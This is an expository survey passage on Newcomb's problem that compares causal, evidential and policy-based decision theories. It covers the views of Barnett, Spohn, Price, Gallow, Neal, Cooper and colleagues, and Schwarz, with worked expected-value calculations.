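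Greene tests decision theories much as a pharmacologist tests drugs. The experimenter varies one thing and holds fixed whatever it doesn't influence. If she varies the act, taking both boxes always adds $1,000. If she varies the decision theory that the agent uses, agents whose theory recommends one box earn more, because the predictor responds to the theory. Both are causal experiments, so for Greene the dispute is about what to vary. He favors varying the theory, since he finds it odd that rationality should hold an agent back once differences in ability, belief and luck have been removed. He also argues that the predictor rewards agents for being expected to take one box, whatever their reasoning, and not for irrationality as such.

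Greene accepts a limit to this argument. If the prediction took place before the agent was born, her decision theory can't have influenced it, and the experiment would instead test whatever produced her. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, finds a related limit by asking which theory a policy-maker should impose on a whole population. With the usual sums in the boxes, the causal theory does better than the evidential theory only if imposing it raises the probability of a two-boxing prediction by less than one in a thousand. That can happen even when the predictor has an excellent record. If it relies on age, sex and education, which happen to correlate with the theories people hold, teaching people a new theory would leave the predictions unchanged. One-boxers' past winnings therefore don't show that a two-boxer would have gained by adopting their theory.

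### Barnett's policy node

Barnett's policy-based causal theory turns the early evaluation into a rule for choosing acts. A policy, in his sense, assigns an act to each decision problem. The orthodox theory, stated for causal graphs, values an act a by

Σ Cr(o | do(ACT = a)) × U(o),

where the sum runs over outcomes o, Cr is the agent's credence, U is her utility, and "do" marks an intervention. Barnett replaces this with

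Σ Cr(o | do(POLICY = π)) × U(o),

where π is the policy of taking act a in the problem she faces. The two theories can use the same graph, in which arrows run from the policy to the prediction and to the act. They differ only in the node on which the agent intervenes.

At 90% accuracy, Barnett's formula gives the same values as Spohn's. It also gives the same verdict as his on the smoking gene, because a person's policy does not influence her genes.

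The policy must exist before the prediction, and Barnett identifies it with the earliest physical thing that faithfully implements the agent's decision procedure. In a human this is some collection of neurons, and in a computer program it is the original source code, even if someone wrote it on a napkin. This answers the timing objection better than Spohn does, because a person's brain can be disposed to respond to the boxes in a certain way before the person has heard of them.

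The earlier the policy, the harder it is to see how the agent controls it. In one of Barnett's examples, two students each build a machine by copying a decision procedure from a professor's whiteboard. The policy node then represents the writing on the whiteboard, so each machine should choose as if it were settling what the professor wrote. Barnett argues that anyone free to choose an act is also free to choose a policy, since a policy is only a set of pairings between problems and acts. An orthodox causalist can reply that a present choice may reveal an earlier policy without influencing it.

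### When both boxes are transparent

Barnett allows that his theory and Spohn's, which he otherwise takes to be equivalent, may differ when the agent observes something after forming her policy and before acting. In a version of Newcomb's problem that Gibbard and Harper described, she learns what is in the opaque box before choosing whether to take the $1,000. Suppose that both boxes are transparent, and the predictor put in the million if it expected her to leave the $1,000 on seeing the million. She looks and sees the million. Taking one box will give her $1,000,000, and taking both will give her $1,001,000. Evidentialists now agree with causalists that she should take both, because her act can't give her any more evidence about the contents.

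Evaluating policies gives a different answer. Consider the policy of leaving the $1,000 if the million is there and taking it otherwise. At 90% accuracy, its expected value is

0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $1,000 = $900,100.

Always taking both boxes has an expected value of $101,000, as before. An agent who follows the better policy and sees the million therefore leaves behind $1,000 that they can also see. Greene accepts this result and regards success in both versions of the problem as a test for a decision theory.

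Barnett's formula yields the same result only if the agent ignores what she has seen. If she assigns probability 1 to the million being in the box, the formula favors taking both boxes by $1,000. Barnett holds that she should ignore such observations, and he defends this with another case. A psychologist tosses a coin. If it lands heads, he pays $1,000,000 to anyone he predicts would have given him $5 on tails. It lands tails, and he asks for the $5. If the psychologist's predictions are always right and the result of the toss is ignored, a policy of paying has an expected value of $499,997.50 and a policy of refusing has an expected value of zero. Barnett would pay, although he admits he knows of no compelling argument for paying in this particular case.

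The causalist objects that when the box is transparent, the agent knows which situation she is in. A one-boxer facing an opaque box could at least say that she didn't know whether the million was there, but here she gives up $1,000 because of what would have happened in a situation that she knows is not hers. Greene notes that Arntzenius calls people who favor one-boxing in this case "insane".

Policy theorists reply that agents who would take the $1,000 rarely see the million. Barnett supports this with Parfit's story of a driver whose car breaks down in a desert. The driver offers a passing motorist a large reward, to be paid when they reach her home, but she cannot lie convincingly. If she would refuse to pay once safe, the motorist can tell and leaves her there. An agent who follows the best policy would pay, so the motorist rescues her, and she needs no device to bind her to her promise.

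In the story, she has a good reason to want to be someone who pays. The orthodox causalist agrees, and would buy a binding device in the desert for the same reason. The dispute is about whether she has any reason to pay once she is home, or to leave the $1,000 once she has seen the million. A policy theorist must say that an act can be rational because it belongs to a good policy, even when the agent is certain that breaking the policy now would make her richer.

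Spohn's 2012 paper doesn't settle the transparent case. He holds that being decided rules out reconsidering, so an agent who had decided early to take one box would presumably still do so when she saw the million. But his reflexive models also allow for later decisions based on new information. If seeing the money leads her to decide again, she should take both boxes, because the prediction has already been made.

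## Changing what is believed to depend on the choice

An agent can accept that she is deciding after the prediction, evaluate only her present act, and still take one box on causal grounds. She needs just a small credence that the contents of the opaque box depend on what she does now.

### How much influence is enough

Call the hypothesis that her choice determines the contents Influence. Let q be her credence in it and p her credence in Full, so that the remaining 1 − p − q goes to Empty. Lewis's formula gives

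- One box: (p + q) × $1,000,000
- Both boxes: p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

One-boxing is better if q × $1,000,000 exceeds $1,000, whatever the value of p, which gives the threshold of 0.001 mentioned earlier. The threshold is low because the opaque box may hold a thousand times as much as the transparent one. With $100,000 in the transparent box, q would have to exceed 0.1. Even if the influence is imperfect, so that the million would have a 0.9 chance of being there with one-boxing and a 0.1 chance with two-boxing, any credence above one in 800 is enough, the same figure as for Spohn's graph.

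Orthodox causalists accept this arithmetic but say that an agent with such doubts isn't facing Newcomb's problem. *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence* (Price 2011) quotes Joyce's definition, on which the agent "must believe that what she does will not affect" the prediction. Neal likewise has his participants ignore the possibility that they are mistaken about the setup. These stipulations exclude such doubts from the thought experiment, but someone who actually met an astonishing predictor might find it hard to keep her doubts below one in a thousand.

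Phyllis McKay considered in 2004 whether such doubts could be reasonable. Neal reports that she wondered whether someone in an apparent Newcomb case might have "reason to believe your actions now can have a causal influence" on the past prediction. She decided that backward causation raises too many new problems, and considered instead whether the predictor might be cheating. That wouldn't require backward causation, since a hidden mechanism could empty the opaque box as the agent reaches for both boxes.

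A long run of correct predictions rules out luck, but it doesn't favor cheating over honest skill, because either would produce it. The agent must then divide her credence between cheating and skill in proportion to how plausible each was beforehand. Suppose she started with a credence of one in 1,000 that someone could honestly predict this well and one in 100,000 that someone had rigged the boxes. After seeing the record, her credence in rigging is one in 101, almost ten times the threshold. So the record can justify one-boxing, but only if honest prediction at that level initially seemed improbable.

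### Letting the past vary with the act

Terence Horgan's 1981 defense of one-boxing does not rely on doubts about the setup. It concerns the conditionals that some versions of causal decision theory use, such as "if I took one box, I would get a million". On Robert Stalnaker's account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, such a conditional is true if its second part is true in the nearest possible world where its first part is true. Which world is nearest depends on what we hold fixed. Stalnaker held the prediction fixed, so the probability of the million was the same whichever act the agent supposed, and this favored two-boxing.

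Horgan holds the predictor's success fixed instead. He reasons that if the agent were to take both boxes, the predictor would have foreseen it and the opaque box would be empty. With a 90% accurate predictor, this conditional and the corresponding one for one-boxing each have a probability of 0.9, so the expected value is again $900,000 for one-boxing and $101,000 for two-boxing.

People do talk this way. If a man carries an umbrella only when the forecast is for rain, we might say that if he were carrying one today, the forecast would have been bad. But he can't improve the forecast by leaving his umbrella at home. Orthodox causalists conclude that conditionals that "backtrack" from an act to its causes may be true but shouldn't guide choices. They hold the past fixed when deciding what to do. Joyce therefore argues that a one-boxer who finds the million must believe that she would have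 got it whatever she did, and so that her choice cost her $1,000.

In *Is there a cost to two-boxing in Newcomb cases?*, Pruss (2010) distinguishes cases where the prediction might have been different if the agent had chosen differently from cases where it would have been the same. He suspects that causalists concede too much when they count the two-boxer's losses as a significant drawback of their theory.

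Horgan can reply that the orthodox preference for a fixed past is itself in dispute, which is a fair point about the meaning of "would". But his conditionals no longer describe what the act causes, whereas Lewis's dependency hypotheses are explicitly about causal dependence. An agent who uses Lewis's formula will one-box only if she believes that her act influences what is in the opaque box, and a backtracking conditional gives her no reason to believe that.

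### Price's account of causal belief

Huw Price tries to supply the missing reason by changing what it means to believe in an influence. He begins with an exception that Lewis made in his theory of chance. Lewis held that a person's credence in an event should normally match its chance, if she knows it, but not if she also has reliable news from the future, for example from a crystal ball. Price imagines a bet on a fair coin:

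| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on heads | $100 | $0 |
| Bet on tails | $0 | $50 |

Calculated from the chances, a bet on heads is worth $50 and a bet on tails $25. Satan then truthfully tells the agent that when she bets, the coin lands tails about 99% of the time. Given this information, the bet on heads is worth $1 and the bet on tails $49.50, and Lewis's exception favors tails.

The problem changes if she can also decline to bet, which pays nothing. Satan's news is then only about what happens if she bets, and Lewis's formula doesn't allow credences conditional on her act. Price argues that the formula must therefore use the chances, which makes heads the better bet, although adding a worthless option shouldn't change anyone's bet. Lewis had noticed that foreknowledge caused problems for decision theory and said he had no firm views about it.

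Price then turns the coin into a Newcomb problem. If the coin lands tails at midnight, $1,000,000 goes into the opaque box. The crystal ball shows tails for 99% of one-boxers and heads for 99% of two-boxers. One-boxing has an evidential value of $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000, yet nobody seems able to influence a fair coin by picking up a box.

His solution is to define causal dependence by its use in deliberation. He proposes that B depends causally on A if and only if an expert agent working out the evidential value of bringing about A would give B a different probability conditional on A. If one-boxing is evidence of the million from the agent's own point of view, by this definition the contents depend causally on her choice, and causal decision theory recommends one box. In the smoking-gene case, an agent who knows her own desires gets no further evidence about her genes from smoking,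 so her genes don't depend causally on her choice and she may smoke. Price recommends one-boxing only in the more "supernatural" versions of Newcomb's problem and sides with orthodox causalists in realistic ones.

Price expects the complaint that this merely relabels evidence as causation, and he lets his readers keep the ordinary notion of a cause if they prefer it. If they do, he says, rational choice does not follow causation in Newcomb's problem, and the agent should follow the evidence. This makes his argument for taking one box less causal, because it doesn't require her act to influence the money. An orthodox causalist can accept Price's use of the word "cause" and still ask whether taking only one box affects what is in it. Price and Liu (2018), in *"Click!" Bait for Causalists*, present the issue as a dilemma for causalists, using Michael Dummett's work on backward causation and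 Lewis's crystal balls.

A causalist can account for the bets on the coin without accepting Price's definition. Her bet has no influence on the coin, so she can use "it will land heads" and "it will land tails" as her dependency hypotheses. If her credence that she will bet is b, her credence in tails is 0.5 + 0.49b. Tails is the better bet when this exceeds two thirds, which means b is above about 0.34. So an agent who expects to bet should bet on tails, with or without the extra option. In the version with boxes, the same two hypotheses make two-boxing better by $1,000. This answer requires her to have credences about her own acts, which Spohn's and Levi's principle rules out.

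According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Adam Bales and J. Dmitri Gallow have both argued that causal decision theory can handle foreknowledge unaided. In *Decision and foreknowledge*, Gallow describes two Christmas presents, one for the agent and one for her sister. One holds a toy and the other a lump of coal. An oracle who sees the future announces that the toy is in whichever present the agent will put a sticker on. Gallow asks what would happen if the agent's choice did not depend on anything in its causal past, including the announcement. In that case, if the coal is in her sister's present and she put the sticker there, the stickered present would contain coal. This differs from the tempting thought that the agent should put the sticker on her own present because the toy would otherwise have been in her sister's.

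Gallow traces the temptation to a confusion between controlling what one should believe and controlling what is the case. In a simpler example, two boxes each hold $100 if a predictor expected the agent to take the left one, and $10 if it expected the right. An evidentialist would pay up to $90 for the left box. A friend who could see inside would think this a waste of money, whatever the boxes held. The example will persuade anyone who already trusts the friend's view, as causalists do. Gallow defends a causal theory with a particular account of what would happen if one chose differently, so his defense doesn't automatically extend to Lewis's version.

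### When the agent may be the simulation

Neal gives a causal argument for one-boxing without backward causation or a new definition. He thinks a predictor could reach moderate accuracy by sorting people into categories, but that accuracy of around 99.99% would require simulating each participant's thoughts. A participant's choice might depend on whether a certain memory surfaces, or whether her pencil breaks during a calculation, so the predictor would have to simulate the room too.

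Neal assumes functionalism, the view that a mind consists in the workings of a system and not in what it is made of. A sufficiently detailed simulation would then be conscious, and its experience would be just like the real participant's. An agent who knows how the predictor works therefore can't tell whether she is the real participant or the simulation. If she is real, taking one box costs her $1,000. If she is the simulation, "taking" one box causes the predictor to put in the million. Let s be her credence that she is the simulation, and suppose that either way she cares about how much the real participant gets. The causal advantage of one-boxing is

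s × $1,000,000 − (1 − s) × $1,000,

which is positive once s exceeds 1/1001. At one half, one-boxing leads by $499,500.

The argument requires the simulated agent to care about the real participant. If she cared only about herself, she would gain nothing from the money, so she should choose as if she were real and take both boxes. Neal thinks such indifference would be bizarre in someone whose thoughts are nearly identical to the real participant's and who is never sure she isn't that person. The physics is more doubtful, since quantum mechanics rules out a perfect copy of a person, and Neal expects that even a good simulation would sometimes choose differently from the original. He also concedes that the scenario may break the rules of Newcomb's problem, because the agent no longer knows that the boxes have already been filled.

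With ordinary predictors, Neal takes both boxes. He describes a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, where the predictor is right 80% of the time. The predictor might be using church lists, library loans or bowling scores, and the participant doesn't know which, or how any of them is connected with her choice. Neal argues that if she knew the whole causal story, she would see that taking both boxes was better, whichever story was true, so she should take both even without knowing it. He suspects that one-boxers are misled by how hard it is to picture so many possible connections. Arif Ahmed, who defends evidential decision theory, replies to arguments of this kind that learning the causal story would change the problem, because the agent's act would then stop being evidence about the box.

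Neal sets aside the case of an agent who merely suspects that there is a simulation. If she thinks that, given a simulation, she has an even chance of being the simulated participant, then a probability of just over 0.2% that there is one is enough to favor taking one box. His advice about ordinary predictors therefore holds only if the agent is nearly certain that nobody is simulating her.

### Extending the argument to other predictors

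Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, ask how far a causalist can justify one-boxing by changing her beliefs about who and where she is. They model one predictor, which is right 75% of the time, as tossing a coin. On heads it fills the opaque box at random, and on tails it simulates the agent and predicts that she will choose as the simulation did. Her probability of being the simulation is controversial. It is 1/4 if she keeps her credence in tails at one half, and 1/3 if she spreads her credence evenly over the three positions she might be in. Both are far above the threshold of 1/1001, so she should take one box.

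They then generalize to cases in which other parts of the world, such as a predictor or a twin, respond to the probabilities with which the agent chooses her acts. If the response is differentiable, they can assign her a credence in being each of those parts, weighted by how strongly that part responds to small changes in her policy. The parts don't have to literally simulate her. A causalist with these credences can always endorse the policy that looks best in advance.

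She may be able to endorse other policies too. A policy passes their test if expected value at that policy does not slope upward toward any act. The slope is zero at the bottom of a dip as well as at a peak, so even a very bad policy can pass. In the 75% example, only one-boxing passes. But in a prisoner's dilemma where one twin decides twice, with no memory of the first time, the other twin's best policy is to cooperate with probability about 0.88. That policy passes, but so do always defecting and cooperating with probability about 0.36, which is the worst policy available.

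Cooper and colleagues also prove that the method can fail when the response jumps abruptly. In at least one such case, the only optimal policy fails the test under every theory of self-location that meets two modest conditions. The theory must give the agent some credence in being any exact copy of her that might exist, and no credence in being in a situation that can't arise.

A causalist may object at an earlier step, to the credences themselves. Cooper and colleagues define the best policy evidentially, by conditioning on the agent's policy, and leave open how the predictor comes to match it. They acknowledge that if the predictor relied on the agent's genes at birth, a later commitment would have no causal effect on the prediction. They suggest that she might still identify with anything that is sure to act as she does. But a table of genetic data, unlike Neal's conscious simulation,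 gives her no reason to wonder which of two people she is.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's functional decision theory also recommends taking one box, but it treats the agent as choosing the output of her decision procedure. Her act and the prediction both depend on that output logically, not causally.

### Interventions and settled contents

If Meek and Glymour are right that the dispute is only about whether the act counts as an intervention, a causalist could one-box simply because she believes that her disposition produces her choice in the usual way, and therefore that she isn't intervening.

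In *Interventionist decision theory without interventions*, Schwarz objects that there may be no interventions to consider. The predictor might be fallible only because it has imperfect access to causes that fully determine the agent's choice, and the agent would still have a decision to make, as a robot would. Schwarz also objects that there may be interventions of the wrong kind, such as random electrical fluctuations in the agent's muscles, which break the link between her disposition and her act but aren't under her control.

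The third objection, which Schwarz takes from Reuben Stern, is that conditioning on an intervention can still reflect a spurious correlation. Suppose an agent gives equal credence to two causal models. In one, an intervention and some good outcome each have a probability of 0.9, and in the other each has a probability of 0.1. Neither influences the other in either model. But the intervention is evidence for the first model, so conditional on it, her credence in the good outcome rises from 0.5 to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If she intervenes for that reason, she is managing the news, because her intervention does not affect the outcome.

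Stern's remedy is to return to Lewis's formula and use causal models as the dependency hypotheses, weighted by the agent's unconditional credences. Schwarz points out that interventions then become unnecessary. By the time the agent chooses, the million is in the box or it isn't, and two models with the same arrows can represent these possibilities, one in which the predictor is certain to have predicted one-boxing and one in which it is certain to have predicted two-boxing. Within each model, her act can't change the probability of the million, even if her disposition caused the act, and taking both boxes adds $1,000. She can therefore be an orthodox causalist without believing that her choice is free of its causes.

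The same method works on Spohn's reduced model, which has an arrow from the act to the prediction and gives the million a probability of 0.9 if she takes one box and 0.1 if she takes both. Splitting it into one model where the million is there and another where it isn't makes the probability 1 in the first and 0 in the second, whichever act she performs. The arrow then makes no difference to the probabilities, and two-boxing pays $1,000 more in both models. An orthodox causalist can therefore accept that the decision caused both the act and the prediction without removing any arrows from the graph.

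Spohn can resist the split only by evaluating the decision at a time when the contents of the boxes are not yet settled. Before the prediction, "the million will be there" isn't a dependency hypothesis, because her decision helps make it true or false. The hypotheses she needs at that point concern what the predictor would do in response to each decision, and on these hypotheses taking one box is better. This reply therefore depends on his assumption that she decided before the predictor filled the boxes.
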